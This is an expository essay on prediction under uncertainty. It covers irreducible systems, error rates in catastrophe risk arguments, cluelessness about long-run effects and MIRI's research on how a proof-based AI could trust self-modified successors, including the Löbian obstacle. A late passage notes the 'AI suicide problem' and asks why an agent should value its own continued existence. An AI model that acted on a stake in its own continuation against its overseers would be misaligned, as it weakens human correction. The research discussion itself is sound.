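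However, nobody had proved that Rule 146 was irreducible. Rule 110 was the only one of the 256 rules known to be able to carry out any computation, and its predictable coarse description is much less useful. That description records only whether a block of five cells contains the pattern 01010. Rule 110 never produces this pattern, so the answer is always no after the start. *Prediction* therefore overstates the result when it describes Rule 110 as becoming "relatively simple and predictable" at a coarse level.

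Israeli and Goldenfeld accept that this example is trivial and offer a better one, an automaton with 14 possible states per cell that can imitate every other cellular automaton. They found a coarse description of it with four states, in which nothing ever changes. The description correctly tracks three kinds of lasting structure and ignores everything else. But the automaton's inventors left part of its rule open, and the description depends on how Israeli and Goldenfeld filled in that part.

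They also tried every way of grouping small blocks and kept the ones that worked, whereas a forecaster usually starts with a question and can't exchange it for an easier one. Their results show that an irreducible system can have predictable features, but not that these include the features a forecaster cares about.

Even coarse questions about Moore's systems can be hard to answer. For ordinary chaotic systems, physicists calculate averages, such as the rate at which particles escape from a region, instead of predicting individual paths. Moore showed that no general method can calculate such averages for systems like the computing ball. Moore called these systems "somewhat contrived" but thought it plausible that three bodies moving under gravity could be equally complex.

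The temperature of a room is predictable because the differences between molecules mostly cancel out. In Moore's systems, a single digit can change everything that happens later. Computers can make large events depend on small details in the same way. If an army will attack only when a codebreaking program finds the enemy's key, a forecaster needs to know whether the program will find it, and can't work that out by averaging over the program's internal steps.

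## Errors in judgments about the far future

Someone who judges what an act will do over ten thousand years can't check the result, as a weather forecaster can the next day, so a mistake in the reasoning may never be corrected. The judgment also has to rest almost entirely on argument, because there is no record of similar cases to compare it with.

### When the argument may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a scientific report which concludes that the chance of some catastrophe is one in a billion. Strictly, that is the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Write X for "the catastrophe occurs" and A for "the argument is sound". Then

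P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The case where the argument is sound contributes just under 10⁻⁹ to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed contributes 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶. The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake, so lowering the reported figure would hardly change the total.

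An error rate of one in a thousand is not a pessimistic guess. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though patients' lives can depend on them.

The correction matters mostly for extreme probabilities. Laskar and Gastineau's simulations put the chance that Mercury's orbit becomes unstable at 0.84%. If there were a one in a thousand chance that the simulations were flawed, and a 50% chance of instability if they were, the figure would rise only to 0.89%. Doubt about an argument that something is nearly certain likewise lowers its probability.

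The hardest number to estimate is P(X | not A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. A flaw removes a reason for confidence but isn't evidence of danger, so it leaves people with whatever they would have believed without the argument. The formula therefore gives no reason to avoid dropping a pencil. Ord and colleagues consider dropping it and not dropping it equally likely to destroy the world, because nobody knows how a falling pencil could do that.

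Particle colliders were a harder case, because physicists had described ways one might conceivably cause a disaster. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ that a black hole made at the Large Hadron Collider would destroy the Earth. Even if the chance of a flaw in the reasoning and the chance of disaster given a flaw were each one in a million, the total chance of disaster would be 10⁻¹², which is 10²⁸ times larger. Ord and colleagues calculated that if society would accept 1,000 expected deaths, and the chance of a flaw were one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and nobody had argued for a figure that low. They did not claim that the collider was dangerous.

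They also apply the formula to their own method. If there is a 90% chance that the method is mistaken and the report's estimate of one in a billion should be used, the overall estimate is 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in ten million. This is still a hundred times the report's figure.

An argument can fail in its background theory, in the model built from that theory, or in the calculations. Only some of these failures involve logical uncertainty, and Ord and colleagues don't distinguish them from the rest. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because he lacked a fact about the world that nobody had yet discovered, which is that radioactive decay heats the Earth. But NASA could have found the error that lost it a spacecraft at Mars in 1999 just by checking the code, because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

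### Assumptions that many steps share

The more steps an argument has, the more likely it is to contain a mistake. According to one analysis, the risk that a collider at Brookhaven, near New York, would create "strange matter" that converts the whole Earth into more of itself was below two in a billion per year of operation. The argument for that figure had about 30 steps. If each step had an independent one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the stated risk.

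Checking the steps of an argument one at a time doesn't protect against an assumption that several of them share. Part of the case for the safety of colliders was that cosmic rays have been causing more violent collisions for billions of years, yet the Earth, the Moon and the stars are still here. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in this reasoning in 2005, when the Brookhaven collider had already been running for five years. Physicists could have noticed it earlier without any new experiment. Observers can exist only where a planet has survived, so they would find themselves on a surviving planet even if most planets had been destroyed. Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the argument using estimates of when planets formed, and calculated a risk below 10⁻¹² a year, so the conclusion still held.

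Several arguments for the same conclusion support it more strongly than one if they can fail independently. If three arguments each have an independent one in 100 chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is one in a million. If there is also a one in 1,000 chance that they share a false assumption, the chance that all three fail rises to about one in 1,000, and a fourth argument resting on that assumption would not reduce it. The same arithmetic applies to the many results that rest on the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

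Shared assumptions can also make a chain of reasoning more reliable than it looks. Ten independent steps, each with probability 0.9, all hold with probability 0.35. If all ten depend on a single assumption with probability 0.9, and nothing else can go wrong, they all hold with probability 0.9. Someone who hasn't worked out how the steps depend on one another doesn't know which figure to use, and may not realize there is a choice.

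### Considerations that reverse a conclusion

An argument can be right about everything it covers and still reach the wrong conclusion because it leaves something out. Bostrom (2014), in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, calls such an omission a crucial consideration, which he defines as one that would overturn the conclusions we would otherwise reach about how to direct our efforts, and so require a major change of direction rather than a small adjustment.

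Some crucial considerations are new facts, while others follow from facts that everyone already had. Ben_West gives an example from chess, where a bishop can apparently win a pawn. A stronger player looking at the same board sees that the knight that seems to protect the bishop is pinned and cannot move, so the capture is a blunder.

*Should you go with your best guess?* (DiGiovanni, 2025) gives a philanthropic example, which it credits to Trammell. The future may be good on average but bad in the cases where someone's help prevented a catastrophe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of possible worlds are careful, survive without help, and are worth 10 units each. The other 10% are careless, survive only with help, and are worth −2 each. The average with help is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−2) = 8.8, but the help makes a difference only in the careless worlds, so its own expected contribution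 is −0.2. Someone who knew all these numbers could still miss this and take the high average as a strong reason to protect the future. If the careless worlds had positive value, the help would be good.

A person who has met several such reversals has to wonder how many remain. Suppose each further consideration has a 0.2 chance of reversing the verdict at that point, independently of the others. If one consideration remains, today's verdict has a 0.8 chance of matching the final one. With three remaining, the chance is about 0.61, and with ten it is about 0.503. Today's verdict is always more reliable than a coin toss, but the difference becomes negligible as the number of remaining considerations grows. Much of the dispute about the far future is over whether a verdict this unreliable should still guide action.

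### Simple and complex cluelessness

In philosophy, "cluelessness" means having no adequate basis for judging whether an act's total consequences are better or worse than an alternative's. *Cluelessness* (Greaves, 2016) is the standard treatment.

Her first example is helping an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, and some of them will conceive a child that day. The delay is very likely to change which sperm fertilises the egg, and therefore which child is born. Everything that child and its descendants do is then partly a result of the help.

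The philosopher J. J. C. Smart thought that remote effects die away like the furthest ripples on a pond. Greaves replies that the number of people whose identity depends on helping the old lady probably grows with each generation. We also can't expect the good and bad effects to cancel out. In a random walk, where each step is equally likely to add or subtract 1, the distance from the start tends to grow with the square root of the number of steps. After 10,000 steps, it averages about 80. The unforeseen effects of helping the old lady, whether good or bad, will almost certainly matter more than the help itself.

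We can still choose sensibly under this kind of ignorance, which Greaves calls simple cluelessness. For every story in which helping leads to a murderous dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which walking past does. If we give these stories equal credence, they cancel out when we compare expected values, and the choice depends only on the visible benefit to the old lady.

That step uses a principle of indifference, which gives equal credences to possibilities when nothing favours one over another. These credences can depend on how the possibilities are divided. Someone who knows only that a book has a single-coloured cover could divide the possibilities into red and not red, giving red a credence of 1/2, or into ten colours, giving it 1/10. James Lenman therefore rejects the reasoning about the old lady. Greaves answers that the principle fails only when applied without restriction,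 and that it clearly works for the paired stories about the old lady.

Complex cluelessness arises when there are real reasons to expect each of two acts to have better long-run effects than the other, and no clear way to weigh those reasons. Hilary Greaves's example is a charity that gives out bednets against malaria. Saving children's lives affects the size of later populations, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so equal credences would be as arbitrary as any others.

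Greaves doesn't discuss logical omniscience, so any connection between complex cluelessness and unfinished reasoning is an inference. The inference seems partly fair, because more calculation could help show what existing data on births and deaths imply about population in 2200. But whether people will invent a cheap substitute for a scarce resource depends on facts that nobody has yet, and whether adding happy people makes the world better is a question about values.

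### A set of credences instead of one

Greaves tentatively suggests describing complex cluelessness with imprecise credences. The person has a set of probability functions rather than a single one, and each is a reasonable way to weigh the evidence. In cases of cluelessness, which act is best depends on which function in the set is used. Greaves allows that the ordinary view, on which each person settles on one probability for each claim, may be right. She also notes that choosing a career or a degree has the same structure, and that most people do it without paralysis.

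In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) draws the stronger conclusion that someone who cares only about doing the most good need not prefer giving to the Against Malaria Foundation over giving to Make-A-Wish, or the reverse. By one estimate, the Against Malaria Foundation, a bednet charity, saves a young child's life for under $4,500. Make-A-Wish spends about $7,500 on average to give a critically ill child a special experience. Mogensen combines imprecise credences, which represent a person's beliefs as a set of probability functions, with the maximality rule, which says that a person should prefer one act to another only if it has the higher expected value according to every function in the set.

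Suppose the set has only two members. Counting all effects, the bednets are better by 500 units under the first and worse by 300 under the second, so the maximality rule gives no preference. If the nets work a little better than expected, the figures might become 510 and −290, and the rule would still give no preference, whereas any small improvement would break a tie.

A person who must have a single best guess can take a weighted average of the two figures. With equal weights, the bednets are better by 100 units, but they are worse if the first function gets a weight below 3/8. Those who defend best guesses need to explain where the weights come from, and those who defend imprecision need to explain why a person who leans towards equal weights should ignore that when choosing.

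Mogensen claims that no compelling decision theory yet gives serious weight to the long run, accounts for how deep the uncertainty is, and still supports the usual ranking of charities, though he does not say that the problem is insoluble.

### The dispute over unawareness

DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, extends the argument from charities to every act. He starts from unawareness, which for him includes picturing distant outcomes too coarsely as well as not thinking of them at all. His argument has three premises:

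- To prefer act A to act B because of its effects on everyone, one must in some sense expect that an idealised version of oneself, able to add up all the consequences, would give A the higher expected value.
- Someone whose grasp of the consequences is coarse enough has no grounds for expecting the idealised self to rate A higher than B, lower, or the same.
- Our grasp of the total consequences of any act is in fact that coarse.

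It follows that concern for everyone, however distant, gives no reason to prefer one act over another. Other reasons remain, such as honesty and compassion, so DiGiovanni denies that nothing matters. The forum that published the argument announced an essay competition for replies, offering up to $50,000 for a solution or a critique decisive enough to advance the debate (Tremlett and Aldred, 2026, *Announcing*).

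Nate Soares, a co-author of MIRI's research agenda, objects to the first premise. He argues that people have to act anyway, and that every act, including waiting, is a bet. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes a similar point about managing risks, where the probabilities are often rough and contested but people still have to choose. DiGiovanni replies that having to choose doesn't give anyone the kind of reason in dispute. A person can pick the bednets because letting children die is wrong, without any view about the year 3000. He seems right, though impartial concern for the future then plays no role in the choice.

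Another way to avoid the first premise is to set aside the effects one is clueless about. In 2025 Kollin, Clifton, DiGiovanni and Macé proposed two versions of this, which they call bracketing. Impartial Partially (2026) explains in *Bottom-Up Bracketing* that one version drops each person for whom it is indeterminate which act is better, then adds up the effects on everyone else. The other looks for the largest groups of people for whom the comparison is determinate. The two versions can give different results. Suppose that under one probability function act A helps Ann by 2 and harms Bo by 1, while under another it harms Ann by 1 and helps Bo by 2. The first version drops both people and gives no answer. The second considers them together and favours A, because their combined gain is 1 under either function. DiGiovanni himself worries that the way one groups effects is arbitrary.

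Defenders of precise and imprecise credences disagree about the second premise. Gregory Lewis points out that skilled forecasters give precise probabilities for difficult political questions and do better than chance. He thinks distant consequences pose similar challenges, so guesses about them should also be better than nothing. DiGiovanni accepts that forecasters have this record but not that it extends to distant consequences. Philip Tetlock, who ran the best-known studies of forecasters, found that experts' accuracy fell towards chance about five years out. Biases could also push intuitions about the far future away from the truth, and nobody has feedback that would show how strongly.

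Lewis and Carl Shulman also say that precise credences lead to better decisions. DiGiovanni calls this circular, because "better" means a higher expected value according to some precise credences. The objection is fair for the far future, but not for forecasts that can be scored once the answer is known, where the results give some reason to trust precise credences.

The third premise depends on how much the missing considerations could change. William MacAskill thinks the unknown effects will cancel out in expectation, as they do for the old lady. DiGiovanni answers that we learn something about the missing considerations from each new one we discover, which breaks the symmetry. A reader, Robi Rahman, replied that people should then update in the direction this information points. DiGiovanni responded that it points in several directions and nobody knows how to add it up.

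Ben_West tries to calculate how much could change. Let v be the current estimate of how much better A is than B, and let R be the expected total of the squared changes that further thought will make to it. Assume that the thinker can't predict which way the estimate will move, a condition much like the one Christiano and colleagues wanted for heuristic estimators. Then the chance that unlimited thought would reverse the verdict is at most

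1 / (1 + v²/R).

If A seems better by 30 units and R is 100, the chance is at most 10%. If R is 900, the limit is 50%, which is too high to be useful. Ben_West proposes estimating R from the size of past revisions, which assumes that people tend to think of the biggest considerations first. Similarly, the chess engine Stockfish searches for longer when its choice of best move keeps changing.

The inequality is a theorem, but applying it requires guessing the value of R. Another reader, Pedro Afonso, objected that heuristics work in chess because engines have learned from huge numbers of games, and no such experience exists for the far future. Suppose the limit on the chance of a reversal is 0.1%, but there is a 5% chance that the estimate of R is badly wrong, in which case a reversal has a 50% chance. The overall chance of a reversal is then about 2.6%, nearly all of it from the doubt about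 R. That would still be low enough to act on. But if DiGiovanni is right that past discoveries are a biased sample, 5% is far too low. Ben_West concedes that the limit may be large, and that it applies only to what someone could work out from the information they have.

### Would unlimited thinking help?

The two sides disagree most about what an ideal reasoner would conclude. Ben_West holds that unawareness is a kind of logical uncertainty. If so, enough thinking would remove it and leave only empirical uncertainty, for which precise credences seem natural. But DiGiovanni says that an imprecise credence is not a range of guesses about the precise credence someone would reach after more thought.

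In an appendix written mostly by Jesse Clifton, DiGiovanni asks whether even logically omniscient agents would have a single set of starting credences. The appendix uses a well-known puzzle about a factory that makes cubes with sides between 0 and 1 metre long. If all side lengths are equally likely, the chance of a side below half a metre is 1/2. The chance is 1/4 if all face areas are equally likely, and 1/8 if all volumes are. An agent cannot calculate which of these assumptions is right. Clifton and DiGiovanni think the same may be true of starting credences about the laws of nature. If so, some imprecision would remain even with unlimited computing power.

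DiGiovanni did bring in logical uncertainty when asked whether people are always clueless. He answered that they "probably" are at present, and explained that he said "probably" because he is uncertain what the evidence logically implies for his third premise. He is evidently willing to give at least a rough probability to a question he hasn't finished thinking through.

The fact that an implication hasn't been computed is therefore a poor reason, by itself, to refuse to give it a precise credence. A credence of 0.1 that a remote digit of pi is a 7 is precise and sensible because so many other digits are known. There is no comparable set of settled cases for guessing the total effects of bednets. None of these authors makes this comparison, which is an inference, but it suggests that the strongest argument for imprecise credences is the lack of feedback, not the unfinished calculation.

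### How quickly effects fade

Christian Tarsney's *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (2022) models a different obstacle, which is that it is hard to predictably make a lasting difference. Longtermism is the view that what we should do now depends mainly on effects in the far future. In the model, an act has a small probability p of putting the world in a better state, such as one where civilisation survives a dangerous century. Each year after that, there is a chance r that some event cancels the difference, perhaps by ending civilisation anyway. The chance that the difference still exists after t years is about e^(−rt).

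If the better state is worth a constant amount v each year, the act's expected value is p × v / r. The difference lasts 100 years on average if r is 1% a year, and 10,000 years if r is 0.01%. The expected value is much more sensitive to r if civilisation spreads through space at a steady speed, because the volume it reaches then grows as t³. The expected value is then proportional to 1/r⁴, so dividing r by 100 multiplies the expected value by 100 million.

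Longtermists respond to the worry that effects fade by arguing that some differences persist. Extinction is the clearest case, since nobody would be left to reverse it. But the children born because someone helped an old lady also have lasting effects, and these can't guide decisions because nobody can tell whether they are good. A difference counts in the model only if it lasts and its direction, good or bad, is predictable.

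Nobody knows r, and averaging over its possible values gives great influence to unlikely low values. Suppose r is 1% with a probability of 0.99 and one in 10,000 with a probability of 0.01. With a constant yearly value, the unlikely case accounts for about half of the expected total. With growth through space, it contributes about a million times as much as the likely one. Tarsney finds that the case for longtermism is robust for people who simply maximise expected value, but that on some plausible views it depends heavily on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs. Ord and colleagues' formula gives reason to distrust such tiny probabilities. In the model, later events can cancel a benefit but can't turn it into a harm, so it doesn't address Greaves's worry about bednets.

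### Thinking longer before irreversible acts

Bostrom advises against acting hastily in ways that can't be undone, and recommends more analysis to find missing considerations. Suppose an irreversible act has a 0.6 chance of improving the future by 100 units and a 0.4 chance of making it worse by 100. Acting now is worth 20 units on average. If a year's thought would reveal which outcome to expect, and waiting loses 5 units, then waiting is worth 0.6 × 100 − 5 = 55, since the act would go ahead only if it was beneficial. Waiting has this advantage because the act can't be undone. If it could be fully undone, someone could start now, think for a year and stop if it proved to be a mistake. The only loss would be the harm done in the meantime.

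Delaying a decision to think more is less valuable if the thinking is unlikely to settle the question. DiGiovanni points out that research which resolves only the tractable parts of a problem can leave the verdict as indeterminate as before, and that publishing the findings could do harm. Delay can also have irreversible effects, as when a disease spreads or an opportunity passes. DiGiovanni therefore applies his argument to caution too, and holds that leaving decisions to better-informed successors faces the same difficulty as acting now.

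His objection is weaker when the drawbacks of waiting are ordinary and the possible loss is total. Postponing a collider experiment for a year while a second team looks for mistakes in the safety argument costs money and delays some physics. If the second team finds a flaw, physicists can fix it before running an experiment that might destroy the Earth.

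## Trusting a smarter successor by proof

Like someone judging an act's effects on the far future, an agent deciding whether to build a successor can't test its decision in advance, and it may be too late to correct a mistake once a smarter successor is running. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied how an agent could use mathematical proof to justify building a successor.

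They named the main difficulty the "Vingean principle" after the writer Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is for people to predict minds smarter than their own. The principle is that an agent must judge a smarter successor without predicting its particular actions. If the agent could work out what the successor would do in every situation, it could choose the same actions itself, and the successor would not be smarter. The agent might still want a helper with greater physical reach, but it would not need the helper's judgment.

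The programmers of a strong chess program are in this situation. They can't predict its move in every position, because if they could, they could play as well as it does. They can still be confident that it will beat them, because they know how it picks its moves.

Some standard planning methods violate the principle. Backward induction works out the best choice at the last step of a plan, then at the step before it, and so on back to the present. An agent that judged its successor this way would have to know what the successor would do at every step. If the successor faced 20 choices in a row with ten options each, the agent would have to go through 10²⁰ sequences of actions. When MIRI announced a 2015 report on the problem, it made a similar complaint about expected utility maximization, the usual model of a rational agent.

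The agent therefore has to reason from general properties of the successor, such as the rule it uses to choose actions. A mistake in that reasoning is much more serious than misjudging one action, which leaves the others unaffected. If the agent wrongly approves the rule, all of the successor's actions may be bad, and so may those of later agents that follow the same rule.

Proof is attractive here because risks build up over many rewrites. Suppose each rewrite had an independent one in 1,000 chance of corrupting the agent's goal. After 1,000 rewrites, the chance of at least one such error would be about 63%. Yudkowsky argued when announcing the paper that proofs avoid this buildup, because everything proved from true axioms is true. A one in 1,000 chance that the axioms are false would therefore stay one in 1,000 after any number of rewrites.

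Proof guards only against mistakes of inference. Even a flawless proof about a program doesn't help if the formal goal leaves out something important or the computer doesn't behave as the proof assumes. Yudkowsky thought proof suited changes to a program because computer chips are so predictable, but he did not think logic was a good way to describe most of the world outside them.

### An agent that acts only on proofs

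In the simplest model, the agent has a formal theory T, such as Peano arithmetic or ZFC, and an exact definition of a safe action, meaning one that meets its goal. It takes an action only if it has a proof in T that the action is safe. Otherwise it takes a default action, such as doing nothing, which we assume is safe.

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) divides an agent of this kind into two parts. One part, the suggester, may be very clever and need not be trustworthy. It proposes an action, together with a proof that the action does at least as well as the default. The other part checks the proof, and the agent performs the action only if the proof is valid. Anyone who believes that the theorems of T are true can see that this agent never does worse than its default, whatever the suggester proposes.

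Now suppose this agent, the parent, is considering whether to build a child that works in the same way and uses the same theory but has a better suggester. The parent would like to argue as follows:

1. The child will depart from its safe default only if T proves that the new act is safe.
2. If T proves that an act is safe, then it is safe.
3. So whatever the child does will be safe.

The parent can prove the first line by reading the child's program. It doesn't have to predict any particular act, so the argument is consistent with the Vingean principle. The difficulty is the second line, which states that T can be trusted. The parent acts only on proofs in T, so it would have to prove this in T itself.

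### Löb's theorem

In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that a theory T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ", for a sentence φ, only if T also proves φ. Löb's theorem covers the same theories as Gödel's incompleteness theorems.

One way to prove the theorem uses Gödel's result that no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency:

- Suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ".
- Add "not φ" to T as a new axiom, and call the result U. Since φ is false according to U, U proves that T does not prove φ.
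- A contradiction in U would amount to a proof of φ in T. U can prove this too, so it concludes that no such contradiction exists. U has then proved its own consistency.
- By Gödel's result, U must be inconsistent. Adding "not φ" to T therefore produces a contradiction, which means that T proves φ.

Let φ be "act b is safe". By Löb's theorem, the parent can prove the second line of its argument for b only if it can already prove that b is safe. It would then have to check the child's possible acts one at a time, which the Vingean principle rules out. It also can't dismiss an unsafe act on the grounds that T would never prove it safe. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so showing that T fails to prove even one sentence would show that T is consistent.

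An agent that relies on proof cannot prove that it should trust the proofs of a successor with the same axioms, even though the agent's designers trusted it because it relies on proofs from those axioms. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Löbian obstacle.

It doesn't help to give the agent an axiom that its whole theory, including this axiom, can be trusted. By Löb's theorem, the enlarged theory would prove every act safe, even the most destructive. In Fallenstein and Soares's version, it would prove that no possible act is worse than the default.

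### Children with weaker axioms

A parent can safely trust a theory weaker than its own. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let T₁ be T₀ together with every axiom of the form "if T₀ proves φ, then φ". A parent that uses T₁ can complete the argument for a child that uses T₀. T₂ is built from T₁ in the same way, and the sequence continues. All of these theories are consistent if a certain very large set exists, which is a standard further assumption in set theory.

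| Generation | Theory | Theories it can trust in a child |
|---|---|---|
| First | T₃ | T₂, T₁, T₀ |
| Second | T₂ | T₁, T₀ |
| Third | T₁ | T₀ |
| Fourth | T₀ | None of these |

Each generation can prove less than the one before. Suppose a machine searches for a contradiction in T₀ and does harm only if it finds one. An agent that uses T₁ can prove that switching the machine on is safe, but the agent's child, which uses T₀, can't. Few practical tasks depend on facts like this, so the loss hardly matters until a descendant uses T₀ and can no longer justify building successors in this way.

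An agent that starts with T₇ can make only seven such rewrites. Fallenstein and Soares treat leaving the program unchanged as a choice of successor too, and an agent that uses T₇ can't prove that its later self is safe if that self will also use T₇. The agent therefore has to move down one theory at every step, even if it doesn't want to change anything else. Even an agent that started with the millionth theory in the series and took one step a second would run out of theories in less than 12 days.

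An agent that must prove it will remain safe might prefer to destroy itself, since it can't trust its own future decisions. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, a summary of discussions at a MIRI workshop, calls this the AI suicide problem. In *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, Paul Christiano asks why an agent without such trust in itself should believe its own continued existence is valuable.

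### Putting the task off forever

Too much trust causes a different failure, the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent wants someone to press a button at some point but doesn't care when. At each step, it can press the button or wait, and if it waits, it will face the same choice at the next step. It reasons that its next version will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed later. If it trusts that proof, it concludes that the button will get pressed either way, so it can wait. Every later version reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button.

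A theory can support this reasoning without contradicting itself. "Somebody will press the button eventually" is false if nobody ever does, but no finite number of steps without a press can refute it. So a theory's consistency is not enough to make trust safe.

An agent that uses ordinary ZFC avoids this trap. The Löbian obstacle prevents it from proving that waiting is as good as pressing the button, so it presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the obstacle is how ZFC solves the paradox, and that anyone who removes the obstacle must be careful not to bring the paradox back. *A simple model of the Löbstacle* describes the same dilemma, in which the strongest repairs lead to inconsistency and weaker ones can lead to endless delay.

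An early repair called "Marcello's waterfall", after Marcello Herreshoff, lets the chain of trust continue forever instead of running out after a fixed number of generations. But because each agent trusts the next to achieve the goal, each is willing to leave the work to its successor, and the goal may never be achieved.

### Trust in a limited class of claims

Benja Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of theories that prove only true things, in which each theory can prove that the next one proves no false Π1 sentences. Π1 sentences are an important class of claims, which say that something a computer can check holds for every number. An example is "At every step, the AI has not yet destroyed the world", provided a program can calculate what happens in the world.

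To trust the next theory's proofs of these Π1 sentences, an agent only needs to know that the theory is consistent. If such a sentence were false, the check would fail at some step, and the next theory could prove this by carrying out the calculation. If it also proved the sentence, it would be inconsistent.

This also blocks the procrastination argument. "Somebody will press the button at some step" is not a Π1 sentence, so the agent can't justify waiting by trusting its successor to have proved it. But the agent also can't rely on a successor to prove any other goal of this form, even when doing so would be harmless.

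Fallenstein and Soares get around part of this limit by giving later rewards less weight. Suppose the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, and the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Everything after the tenth step can then add at most 1/1,024 to the total. A claim that one plan is at least as good as another becomes a claim about every finite stretch of steps, allowing for the most that the remaining steps could add. A computer can check the claim for each stretch, so the whole claim is a Π1 sentence.

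Not everyone wants an agent to value the future like this. With these weights, a civilization that flourishes for ten steps and then dies out has at least 99.9% of the value of one that flourishes forever. In the discussion *The procrastination paradox relates to the following problem*, Jessica Taylor thought discounting probably removes the difficulty. But she also asked whether a wonderful civilization could last for any length of time, then end, and be almost as good as one that lasts indefinitely. Slower discounting lengthens the time but doesn't avoid the question.

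The agent also still has to replace its theory at every step. It can trust a slightly altered successor but not an exact copy of itself, so it would want to rewrite itself every time it examined its own code.

### Keeping the same axioms

Another of Fallenstein's ideas, parametric polymorphism, lets the agent keep its theory. The theory includes a number κ without specifying its value. Under the theory's trust axiom, if κ is above 0 and the theory proves a claim about κ, then the claim is true of κ − 1.

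Suppose the agent at step t acts only on a proof that the world will stay safe up to step t + κ. Its successor, at step t + 1, will act only on a proof of safety up to step t + 1 + κ. The trust axiom lets the agent accept the successor's conclusion with κ − 1 in place of κ, which gives safety up to step (t + 1) + (κ − 1) = t + κ, as the agent needed to prove. If κ is 0, the agent only has to show that the world is safe at step t, before the successor acts.

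The agent can't use Löb's theorem with this axiom to prove that everything is safe, because the axiom gives it a slightly weaker claim than the one its successor proved. An outsider can also see that the theory is reliable. When κ is 0, the trust axiom has no content, so all the theorems are true. The axiom is therefore true when κ is 1, which makes the theorems true there too, and so on for every number. If the agent proves that the world will stay safe up to step t + κ, an outsider can conclude that it will stay safe forever, but the agent can't.

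This agent doesn't procrastinate either. If its goal is to press the button by step t + κ, it can't prove that waiting is acceptable, because κ might be 0, which would make the deadline now.

The agent still cannot fully trust an exact copy of itself. Suppose it faces a hard decision and sees the copy, in the same situation, settle on some act. The copy has proved that the act keeps the world safe up to step t + κ, but the agent can conclude only that it does so up to step t + κ − 1, so it has to do all the work again. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* calls this the imitation problem. Yudkowsky objected that the agent trusts its later versions only because they are in the future, so it still wants them to differ from itself in exactly the way that the passing of time makes them differ.

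A reader of the workshop summary thought that the agent was right not to imitate its copy. If the agent accepted any act it expected itself to take, someone could make it take any act by telling it that it was about to do so, because it would conclude that the act must be safe. The summary now specifies that the copy reached its decision independently. At least one agent has then reasoned about the decision, so copying it seems reasonable.

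An agent can have the same trouble trusting its own past reasoning. If it proves a difficult theorem, writes it in a notebook and reads it a week later, it knows that it once proved the theorem, but it can't infer the theorem from that without the kind of trust that Löb's theorem rules out. Nik Weaver suggested letting the agent act on "it is provable that φ", or "it is provable that it is provable that φ", as it would act on φ. This works for the notebook, but not for a successor, because the agent can't tell in advance how many layers of "it is provable that" the successor's reasoning will involve.

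In 2015, Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar implemented the basic machinery for polymorphism in HOL, a logic used for computer-checked proofs. Their example is an operating system that can rewrite its own code but must never overwrite a certain file. An outside expert in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) knew of no earlier system that supported such reasoning to any chosen depth in a general-purpose logic, but pointed out that nobody had yet tried this one on an actual self-updating program.

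### Do obstacles to proof matter for other agents?

Hardly anyone expects a real AI system to act only on proofs, and MIRI conceded in 2015 that this was unlikely. The obstacle therefore matters mainly if a similar one affects agents that reason in other ways.

A reader of Yudkowsky's 2013 announcement doubted this, arguing that there might be ten billion different models of AI, all about equally likely to resemble the real thing, so work on any one of them would almost certainly be irrelevant. Yudkowsky replied that an exact model at least lets people state what is wrong with it. For example, he said that a proof remains valid when new facts come in but a probability can go down, so the method does not carry over directly to agents that use probabilities. His reply is a good reason to start with a simple model, but it doesn't show that its problems will reappear elsewhere.

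Open Philanthropy, which was considering a grant to MIRI, collected its reviews partly to judge this question. One of its own technical advisers understood MIRI to believe that all good reasoning would resemble logical reasoning so closely that obstacles to proof would also hinder practical reasoners. The adviser was sceptical, and thought that agents which judged their own reliability from the kinds of evidence people use would probably not have the problem. A second adviser expected real agents to rely on heuristics and use logic only where it was useful. Even for agents that did rely on proof, this adviser saw easier solutions, such as a long finite series of theories, or a modular design in which the agent could improve some components as long as they kept certain simple properties.

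Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, replied that the first adviser's description "doesn't quite capture" MIRI's reasoning. The systems he had in mind did not need to resemble theorem-provers any more than people do. MIRI used logic because it was the main tool mathematics had for handling claims such as "this program outputs 7", and would use better tools when they became available. He agreed that sound probabilistic reasoning would probably avoid these problems, and noted that people more or less manage to trust themselves.

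That comparison with people is weaker than it looks. Another reader of the 2013 announcement pointed out that people don't rewrite their own minds much, so their trust in themselves hasn't been tested in the same way.

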